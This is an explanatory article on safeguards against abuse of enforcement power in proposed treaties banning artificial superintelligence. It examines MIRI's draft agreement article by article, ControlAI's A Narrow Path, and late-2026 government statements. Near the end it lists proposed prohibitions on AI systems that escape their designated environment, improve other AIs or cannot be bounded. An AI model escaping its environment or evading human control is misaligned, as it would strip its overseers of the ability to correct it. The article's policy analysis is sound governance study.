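# Safeguards against abuse of power in proposed treaties to ban superintelligence

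## What a ban on superintelligence would require, and how its enforcer could abuse it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Since 2024, several research institutes and campaign groups have published draft treaties and plans under which states would jointly forbid anyone to build it. Because companies and governments both want ASI, a ban would need an enforcer, which would hold wide powers over computers, researchers and other states. The drafters have written clauses to limit those powers. Whether the clauses would bind an enforcer that wanted to escape them is a separate question from whether a ban is wise, and both supporters and opponents should answer it.

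How far the enforcer's power extends depends partly on how the treaty defines what it bans. The fullest draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The paper argues from the ordinary definition given above, but its treaty text defines ASI as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from the campaign group ControlAI, sets the bar at systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Inspectors cannot measure either property in a system that nobody has built. The MIRI draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its technical limits without permission is trying to build ASI. In practice, the ban covers activities that lead towards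 ASI, and whoever sets the technical limits decides how many of those activities are banned.

### Why chips, and why every country

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds. A computation called a training run sets or changes these parameters automatically, and the result is opaque even to the people who ran it. Scher and colleagues cite this opacity as one reason to doubt that anyone could make a superintelligent system share human interests. They also consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

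Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The MIRI draft would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Leading developers had already passed the upper limit when the draft appeared. According to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, there were about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025.

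Runs of that size need AI chips, specialised processors that developers use by the thousand. One common chip, the Nvidia H100, performs about 990 trillion operations a second in the number format the draft uses as its standard. Under the draft, states would have to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, sixteen H100s would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Chips are easier to control than software because they are expensive and come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses.

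A ban cannot rely on counting chips alone, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could do that in a week, and a cluster of that size is just small enough to go undeclared. Scher and colleagues conclude that a ban must also stop research into better training methods. Otherwise, monitoring would have to extend to smaller and smaller machines, and eventually to consumer computers, which they think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

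They also insist that a halt must cover every country. In late 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer overtook them. These estimates are rough and already a year old. Although the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has survived the arrival of several nuclear states outside it, the drafters think a ban on ASI could not survive one failure, because a single ASI anywhere would endanger everybody. Anyone who accepts this reasoning must also accept that the enforcer will act against states that never signed.

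### The powers a ban needs

The enforcing body is whoever decides on and carries out enforcement of the ban. The term covers both an international agency and powerful states acting under the treaty. In most of these plans, the states matter more than the agency.

To limit training, the enforcing body has to know where the chips are, so it keeps a register of them and approves their movement. The register holds only what owners declare, so the body also needs inspectors, who can see training code and data at declared sites and visit suspected ones at short notice. Because methods improve, it must also forbid some research and monitor the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. None of this stops a government that breaks the ban openly,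 so the drafters also provide for export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, they allow what they call Protective Action, which means sabotage, seizure or military force.

The same paper concedes that parts of its scheme "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", including centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. It replies that racing to build ASI would concentrate power even more, and that governments already hold powers of this kind. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, controls the export of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The comparison is fair for each power separately but weaker for all of them together, because a ban would apply them all to one technology, and AI, unlike enriched uranium, is in everyday use in places such as hospitals, banks and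 newspapers.

### Four forms of abuse

Abuse here means using the enforcement powers for something other than stopping ASI, or going well beyond what is needed to stop it. It can take at least four forms, and a clause that prevents one may not prevent another. The examples below are hypothetical.

The enforcer's mandate can grow. Suppose a treaty requires registration for clusters of more than sixteen chips. Some years later, the enforcer cites better algorithms and lowers the limit to four, then to one, and then includes the processors in games consoles because someone could train a model on those too. Each step has a technical reason, but by the end most of the world's computing needs a license from an agency created to prevent ASI. Outsiders would find this growth hard to judge because some of it would be warranted. If algorithms do improve threefold a year, a fixed limit will soon stop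 working. A good safeguard has to allow the justified changes and block the rest.

Governments can use information collected to enforce a ban for other purposes. For example, an inspector at a drug company's data centre could see the code and data behind an unreleased medicine and report home, and a year later a firm in the inspector's country could file the patent. Or an interior ministry could check the list of AI researchers it keeps for treaty purposes against photographs of a demonstration. In both cases, the information would have been collected lawfully. The victims may never learn of the misuse, so a right to complain is of little use to them unless someone else keeps a record of who looked at what.

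Selective enforcement requires no new power. For example, two countries might each hide a cluster of 200 chips, and the one allied with a leading state receives a private letter while its rival loses its chip imports and then its data centre. Rules about how much force a state may use do not address this unequal treatment, since a punished country may well have broken the treaty. In the extreme case, a government uses the treaty as a pretext to destroy a neighbour's military computing site, accusing the neighbour of working towards ASI and declaring the evidence too secret to publish.

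Finally, the treaty's leading members can keep their powers after the ban is no longer needed. By 2050, for example, most specialists might believe they know how to build ASI safely. If the restrictions end only when the leading members all agree, those members, after two decades of deciding who may buy advanced chips, might find reasons to wait. They could do so without bad faith, since caution and self-interest would both favor waiting, and an outsider could not tell which motive had decided their vote. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades, and they leave the exact conditions for lifting it open to debate.

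### Four questions to put to a safeguard

A safeguard is a clause or arrangement meant to limit what the enforcing body can do. (Nuclear treaties use the word for inspections of nuclear material, which is a different thing.) Wording alone is a poor guide to whether a safeguard will work. Four questions get closer:

1. Who can invoke it?
2. Who decides whether the enforcing body has broken it?
3. Can the enforcing body change or ignore it?
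4. What happens if it does?

A hypothetical treaty clause might read, "Inspectors shall use what they learn only to verify compliance." If only governments can invoke it, the drug company in the example above depends on its own government's willingness to quarrel with a great power. If complaints go to a council where the inspector's country holds a veto, that country can block a ruling against itself. If the council can also rewrite the inspection rules, it can make the same conduct legal in future. And if the only penalty for misuse is a letter of regret, a state may decide that the patent is worth the penalty. The clause becomes a real limit if companies can complain to an independent tribunal with the power to suspend the inspectors' access, and if the council cannot amend the clause. A weakness in any one of these arrangements is usually enough to make it ineffective again.

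### The proposals

This section relies mostly on two documents. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, to be led by the United States and China, is a complete treaty text in fifteen articles. *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, is a three-phase policy plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. It calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed".

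Several other proposals are looser or narrower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. States would pause AI under this treaty once AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada published in 2024, sorts AI into tiers of risk and would prohibit only the most extreme tier, until sufficient safety measures exist.

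In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, released a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture*, the compact starts from the idea that some AI failures may leave no second chance. The same month, the group behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI advances, published an essay that proposes slowing progress toward superintelligence without banning it. A co-author told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

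### Where matters stand in late 2026

No treaty banning ASI exists, and none of the main intergovernmental statements of autumn 2026 calls for one. Because these safeguards have never been used, evidence about them has to come from the draft treaties, technical studies, critics, and older treaties with similar clauses.

The United States and China, which MIRI's draft would put in charge, are not close to wanting that role. In September, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Days later the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was reported to be meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name overstates the dialogue's focus on superintelligence, because the White House said the two leaders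 had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese statement refers only to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but by mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). MIRI's sketch of the path to a treaty places secure channels between officials early, before any negotiated limit on training.

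Other governments have asked for more. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September and signed by 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The text gives this institution no power to punish, and neither the United States nor China signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November, signed by nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise common evaluation methods and incident reporting, and the policy makers among them also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, but the declaration creates no enforcing body.

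On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants humans to keep control of AI, which is different from banning superintelligence.

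Burnham's government has declined to back a ban at home. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of ASI in the United Kingdom. More than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to support it and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, but the government does not consider the bill the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled legislation that would ban ASI permanently. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

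## What MIRI's draft agreement says

MIRI's draft has a preamble and fifteen articles, most followed by notes in which Scher and colleagues explain their choices and point to older treaties. They offer the draft as an example for negotiators to work from. They describe its numbers as best guesses, leave many definitions to unwritten annexes, and expect governments to spread the contents over several agreements. Negotiators could probably fix some of the gaps below quickly, but the gaps still deserve attention because MIRI presented the same text in its May 2026 summary.

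### The two organs

Article III joins all the signatory states in a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council governs the coalition, and its only initial members are the United States and China. It sets overall policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site suspected of a violation. The second organ, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), coordinates monitoring and proposes technical rules. The Council oversees the CTB and appoints the Director-General who runs it.

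The Council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. Each member can also veto any decision of the CTB, so either founding member can stop almost anything the other wants. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, but can be recalled by the Council, and Article III lists no required grounds for recall. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves.

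States outside the Council have fewer rights. They may ask for a challenge inspection, complain about another member, recommend amendments and attend review conferences. Each also sends a representative to the CTB's Research Controls division, which defines which research is forbidden. That seat is probably their most useful right, since these states have no vote on policy, money or amendments. The Council may invite selected states to its debates and show them sensitive information.

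The draft has no procedure for admitting new Council members beyond its general rule that changes to the governance structure need an amendment. Scher and colleagues leave membership to negotiation and expect that powerful states, or those with particular leverage over AI development, might join. They want few members, because an agreement is easier to adapt when few states have to agree. MIRI's summary describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two founders.

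### How far the mandate reaches

Article VIII begins with a limit. The agreement restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. The article then lists what this covers:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper in computation
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for evading the thresholds
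- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft keeps research on specific applications legal and encourages it, provided that it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks. Under Article IV, the CTB can also exempt whole kinds of training, such as training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations, even above the size at which the ban otherwise applies.

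The Research Controls division sorts restricted research into Controlled Research, which governments must monitor, and Banned Research, which they must prevent. Governments also may not fund, teach or publish Banned Research. A public university that taught efficient training methods could therefore put its government in breach of the agreement if the division had classed those methods as Banned.

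Article II.2(a) works against these limits by presuming that unauthorised training above the thresholds is aimed at creating ASI. Suppose a hospital group adapts an old AI model to read X-rays, using 2 × 10²³ FLOP without authorisation. That is twice what the draft allows for further training of an existing model. The group's purpose is medical, and Article VIII encourages medical research, but the treaty would still presume that the group aimed to create ASI. Article II provides no way to rebut that presumption.

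The presumption matters because Article XII allows force against activities "aimed at" ASI, and it lets an enforcer rely on the size of the training run instead of evidence of what the hospital group intended. Several other conditions, including necessity and proportionality, would still protect the hospital. The drafters have a practical reason for some such presumption, since someone could easily pass off a secret ASI project as medical research. A narrower version could let the accused show what the training was for.

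Article II.3 defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating ASI, and lets the CTB elaborate and modify their scope through its work. Article VIII likewise lets the Research Controls division redefine restricted research as conditions change. The mandate can therefore grow beyond the narrow sentence that opens Article VIII without a formal amendment.

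Article XIV sets an outer limit by requiring an amendment for any fundamental revision of an article's purpose, but the text does not explain how to tell a fundamental revision from a technical one. Scher and colleagues also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes harmless software such as spellcheckers.

### Limits on training, chips and inspections

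Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without a report or an inspection. Runs between that threshold and the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP must be reported. If a Brazilian company wants to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP, for example, Article IV requires Brazil to first send the CTB a report with all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the computation. CTB staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of their access and protections against copying.

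American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre. They check that the code uses only techniques on the CTB's whitelist, and they approve the run in writing, demand changes or refuse. They may not remove storage devices or data. During training, the CTB can request copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer and provides no appeal against a refusal.

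Approval has to come before the run because large data centres are so fast that an inspector who arrived the next morning would be too late. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in under two minutes and 10²⁴ in under three hours.

The draft has a separate rule for older models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. They accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, so they would ban only further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

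The draft calls any set of AI chips above the sixteen-H100 limit a covered chip cluster. Under Article V, each state has 120 days to gather these clusters into declared facilities and to submit a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give the CTB 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and wait for approval.

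Owners of data centres and clusters keep their property. A large data centre can stay where it is. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Article VII allows less intrusive checks at sites that matter to national security, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could damage the agreement if other states thought them unfair.

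Some of the hardware powers go beyond counting and monitoring chips. If the CTB cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off (Article VII.3). The monitoring devices that the CTB may require include a remote switch with which the Council could disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". The switch would work on a bank's cluster as well as on a secret laboratory's, so the meaning of "cannot be verified" would matter a great deal. Article VI lets the Council cap the total number of AI chips made each year. The sixteen-chip threshold can also change, and the authors mention eight as a possible future figure.

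The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, which is its clearest numerical limit. Each inspection requires credible information about dangerous AI activities and the Council's consensus. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the state requesting the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The inspectors may give the Council only information relevant to the agreement.

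The Council can change the cap of 20 by consensus. The cap also does not cover most of the monitoring in the draft, including the continuous checks at declared sites and what governments learn through satellites, signals interception and cyber methods. Article X requires that states' use of these methods comply with international law but does not limit how often they use them.

Article IX covers researchers. Each state must have an agency that keeps in contact with people working near restricted topics and penalises those who work on those topics. The penalties must be proportionate to the offence and strong enough to deter. The CTB may track researchers' employment, arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview them, and place auditors from the two countries inside selected organisations. A researcher's home government may oversee an interview to prevent misconduct.

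### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

The CTB must take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets (Article X.1). When it tests a company's model, other states may receive a summary of the results but not access to the model (Article XIII). Reports on researchers should keep sensitive information confidential as far as possible.

Article X.4 makes a large exception to confidentiality by having the CTB give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Neither government would trust an agency's word about the other, so each wants to do its own analysis. Confidentiality therefore protects a German chemical company against its French competitors and the press, but not against the governments of the two countries with the leading AI industries. The company's raw training data should stay on its premises, because inspectors may not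 remove data, but registers, declarations and inspection results go to both governments.

No article requires governments to use this information only for checking compliance. The draft also sets no specific penalty for leaks, except those that expose a whistleblower. In their notes, Scher and colleagues observe that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, face criminal penalties for leaks, but their own text has no equivalent rule. The drug company in the earlier example, whose unreleased medicine an inspector describes to his government, would have some protection when inspectors enter its data centre but very little afterwards.

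The draft gives whistleblowers stronger protection on paper. Article X.2 covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and others, as well as family members and close associates who help them or are at risk. States may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them for a good-faith report, and any contract term that forbids such a report is void. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) runs confidential channels that accept anonymous reports, and member states must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

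Protection for somebody who reports abuse by the enforcing body would depend on the kind of abuse. The clause covers credible information about "violations of this Agreement" and about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Its examples, like those in the accompanying notes, are all ways of evading the ban: hidden chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training and false declarations. But the general wording is broader than the examples. It should cover an air force officer who reveals that her government used the treaty as a pretext for seizing territory, which violates Article XII, and a CTB employee who reveals that a colleague exposed an informant, which violates Article X.

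Many abuses by the Council would not clearly violate any article. For example, it could lower a threshold to hurt one country's industry, pursue its rivals' small breaches while ignoring its allies' large ones, or pass a company's secrets to a domestic competitor. An official who revealed any of this would have no clear claim to protection. The protection also covers only reports to the coalition or a member state, not reports to a newspaper, a court or a parliament.

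The CTB must protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but Article X.4 also requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives. The draft does not settle which duty prevails, so a CTB employee with evidence against either government would have good reason to report anonymously. A sentence exempting whistleblowers' identities from Article X.4 could remove the conflict.

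### The use of force

Article XII, which covers Protective Actions ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, contains the draft's most detailed limits on the enforcer. Any member state may take such action once it has credible evidence that someone is pursuing ASI in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. It does not need the Council's permission first, and the target may be a state that never signed. The article's stated basis is the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, interpreted as allowing pre-emptive action because ASI could arrive so quickly.

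Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, has since written that a defensive military coalition is a key way to understand the agreement, and compared it to past coalitions of former enemies against an urgent common threat. On this view, it makes sense to leave the decision to individual governments, because allies rarely wait for a committee to decide when they think an attack is coming.

A Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing the regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. The draft forbids annexation and permanent occupation outright,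 which leaves temporary occupation possible.

The acting state must also publish its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop, and promise to stop when those conditions are met. It must end the action when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the equipment, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed.

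These rules would clearly prohibit some abuses, such as bombing a neighbour's data centre and then annexing the province around it. They are weaker against a hasty strike. The duty to try other measures first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the article itself stresses the scale and speed of ASI-related threats, so a government could describe almost any case as time-sensitive. It may also delay its public statement for as long as security requires, possibly until long after the strike.

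In return for these conditions, the other members agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. This is a serious concession for a member that is itself the target. It applies only to actions that meet the article's requirements, so its effect depends heavily on who judges whether an action meets them.

The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but Article XII sets no deadline for the review. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, Article XI lets it require more monitoring of the offender, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions in turn. This list is open-ended but does not include compensation for the victim.

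Any member can also complain about misuse of force without waiting for the review. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the matter can go to the Council. States outside the agreement, companies and individuals cannot use this procedure, although much of the draft's enforcement is directed at states that refuse to join.

Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines measured in hours and days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Many treaties leave out any mention of force. They included it partly to make the deterrent clear and partly because a treaty cannot limit force without mentioning it.

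### How long the powers last

The draft has one sunset clause, which limits how long emergency changes last. Under Article III, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the clusters that states must declare or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. For example, if the Director-General lowered the cluster limit from sixteen chips to eight on 1 March and the Council did nothing, the limit would return to sixteen at the end of the month.

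This is a sensible way to combine speed with control. But the article does not address whether the Director-General could issue the same order again the next day. A bar on repeating an emergency order without new evidence would close that gap.

The text is ambiguous about whether ordinary technical changes need the Council's agreement. In Article III, the CTB "proposes" them, which suggests that they do. In Article XIV, the CTB "may change" many definitions and methods, subject to a veto. On that reading, changes take effect unless the Council vetoes them, so a long series of small extensions could take effect without any government having voted for them.

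The agreement as a whole has unlimited duration. Three years after it takes effect, and every three years after that, the Council must convene a conference of all members to assess how it is working. No part of the agreement lapses if the assessment is unfavorable, and Article XIV gives the conference no power to change the agreement. Amendments take effect by consensus of the Council alone. The Council must circulate a proposed amendment to all members with its reasons, and must consider their recommendations but need not follow them.

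A member can leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must either move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory and into Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it can still be the target of Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues want leaving to be hard because one departure could restart the race. They mention even tougher options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. But a country that leaves because it believes the Council is abusing its powers would surrender the same chips as one that leaves to build ASI. Leaving is often the last protection a treaty gives its weaker members, and here they would lose most of their AI industry by doing so.

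No article states when the ban should end. Scher and colleagues discuss this only in the body of their paper, where they suggest several conditions:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with years of success behind it
- an established consensus that its methods would work on ASI
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
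- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI further

World leaders might also require that unemployment, concentration of power or geopolitical instability be dealt with before the ban is lifted. These are reasonable aims, but they are hard to measure, and the paper does not specify whose consensus would count. They are not in the treaty text, so they would not bind the Council. If all of them were met, other states would have a good argument for lifting the ban but no legal means of doing so.

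### The authors' own view of the danger

Scher and colleagues list "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the drawbacks of their plan, along with lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead in AI, possible leaks of sensitive information, and losses to industry and financial markets. They still prefer the plan to a race, which they say might leave one to ten people in control of ASI.

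That argument compares the proposed ban only with a race. It leaves open whether a better-drafted ban would be safer, so one can accept it and still want tighter clauses. In a single sentence, the paper proposes three remedies for cases where carrying out the agreement at home would expand a government's power: multilateral controls, narrow scoping of authority, and transparency measures.

The draft agreement contains some safeguards of each kind, mostly at the international level. Two rival governments must both approve a training run, Article VIII limits the research ban to certain topics, and a state that uses force must publicly explain its actions. There are fewer domestic safeguards. Article IX requires every government to create or empower an agency that monitors researchers and can punish them, but it does not require court warrants, a right of appeal or an independent inspector.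 The agreement apparently would not prohibit an interior ministry from checking its list of AI researchers against photographs of a demonstration.

The draft also requires little transparency in routine matters. The CTB does not have to publish regular reports, and it may share detailed test results with the public only if the Director-General judges that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. When Scher and colleagues announced the draft in November 2025, they said they planned another post on the threat of authoritarianism under the agreement.

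### What changed between versions

An earlier version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for such a ban. That version puts an International Superintelligence Agency in charge, with a vote for every member state, instead of a coalition led by two powers.

| Subject | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
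|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Conference of all members with one vote each, and a council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Council of the United States and China, with room for others |
| Council approval of a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus |
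| Budget | All members pay | Council members pay |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval, though it can extend the period | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
| Information on declared training runs | Agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation, then informs all members | CTB shares it with the United States and China |
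| Council's review of force | Council reports to the conference of all members | No report to other members |
| Amendments | Any member can propose one, and any member can block it | Council decides by consensus |

Most of the outside checks in the earlier draft came from the conference and the ten elected seats, and disappeared when those were removed. Small states lost their votes, their power to block amendments and their right to be told how the council had judged a use of force. Companies lost the rule that treated the agency's silence as consent, though that rule was weaker than it looks because the agency could extend its review without limit and the company's government could only appeal against the delay.

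The annotations on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site had already discussed a bilateral arrangement as an alternative to a central agency. They warned that a central agency demands a great deal of trust, and that states might doubt its independence from its most powerful members. A bilateral arrangement would require its parties to give up less autonomy. The November draft goes much of the way towards such an arrangement, which may make the US and Chinese governments more likely to accept it and other governments less likely to.

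In the newer notes, Scher and colleagues still write that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties". That was true of the older design, in which any state could block an amendment, but under the present Article XIV the support of two governments is enough.

The November text is better for researchers than the earlier draft. The earlier draft restricted any work that made frontier AI more capable or efficient, along with all AI research outside machine learning, and had no general exemption for specific applications. It also let the agency monitor researchers' "whereabouts" and employment status, while the November text lets it monitor only their employment status. The earlier draft's notes cited a 1946 American law as a possible model for severe penalties. That law allowed death or imprisonment for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. The November notes refer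 to fines and imprisonment under the same law and add that the precedent may not apply directly.

The later draft also added the rule against removing data from a training site and the home government's right to oversee interviews, and it expanded on the gentler checks at sensitive facilities, which the earlier draft already allowed. But it also gave the enforcing body new tools: the whitelist of permitted techniques, the Council's remote switch and the cap on chip production. Both drafts have nearly the same limits on force, whistleblower clause, cap of 20 inspections, thirty-day rule for emergency changes, three-year reviews and twelve months' notice for withdrawal.

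The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI omits the articles, referring readers to the full paper. Its account of the organs, the thresholds, the authoritarian risk and the three remedies is unchanged. It adds a reference to a public statement of late 2025, whose signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to implement such a prohibition, but their conditions for lifting the ban are unchanged and do not include public support.

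## What ControlAI's A Narrow Path says

*A Narrow Path* starts with a new regulator in each country and then moves to international measures, whereas MIRI's draft starts with a pact between two governments and leaves most domestic enforcement to each of them. *A Narrow Path* is a policy plan, so legislatures would still have to write the laws, and many of its safeguards are principles for those laws to follow.

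The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop the development of AI that nobody can control. In Phase 1, Stability, they would add international institutions so that these controls survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue governments or private groups to build superintelligence. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and engineers would work out how to build AI that is safe by design, as the foundation for powerful AI under human control.

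### Twenty years as a target

*A Narrow Path* says that the Phase 0 measures, if countries carry them out correctly, "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". The figure is an estimate of how long the measures should work, not a date when the restrictions end, though people sometimes call Phase 0 a 20-year moratorium. The plan as a whole aims at a solution that lasts at least 20 years.

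If a country passed the Phase 0 laws in 2027 with a 20-year sunset clause, the regulator would lose its powers in 2047 unless parliament voted to renew them. With a target instead, the regulator would keep its powers until parliament voted to repeal them.

Ending the ban itself on a fixed date, such as 2047, would be dangerous if nobody had learned to control ASI by then, and companies that knew the date could stockpile chips in advance. But a legislature could put a sunset clause on the regulator's harshest powers and leave the ban in place.

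The plan moves to the next phase when the current one has met its aims, so Phase 2 begins once countries have prevented rogue development and built a stable international system. Somebody has to judge when that has happened, and if the enforcing body does, it decides how long to keep its own powers. Other plans share this difficulty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing agreements and lists possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI, but starts by observing that the right conditions remain unclear.

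### Four restrictions

Phase 0 restricts AIs that improve other AIs, systems that can escape the environment they run in, and systems whose behaviour nobody can bound or predict. It also requires licences for models above a certain size. ControlAI campaigns for a similar scheme in a short brief that it wrote for lawmakers in any country. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* lists four prohibitions:

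- **No superintelligent AIs.** A system must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **No unbounded AIs.** Nobody should develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.
- **No environmental breakout.** A system must not be able to escape its designated environment or reach external systems and networks.
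- **No AIs improving AIs.** A system should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that humans did not write directly.

The first prohibition would ban some systems that ControlAI does not call superintelligent. ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan defines superintelligence as outmatching all of humanity combined, and a system could surpass human intelligence in general tasks long before that. The lower threshold may be a sensible safety margin, but a regulator applying the brief would have to decide what counts as a general task and which humans to use for comparison.

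The rule on breakout covers access to outside systems "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the degree or scope of that access unsafe by design. An AI assistant that logs into its owner's email and books a train ticket is accessing outside systems with authorisation. The regulator could allow this and forbid the same assistant from managing a bank's servers, which seems reasonable. But it could also forbid one company's assistant and allow a competitor's, and the wording would give the first company little basis for challenging the decision.

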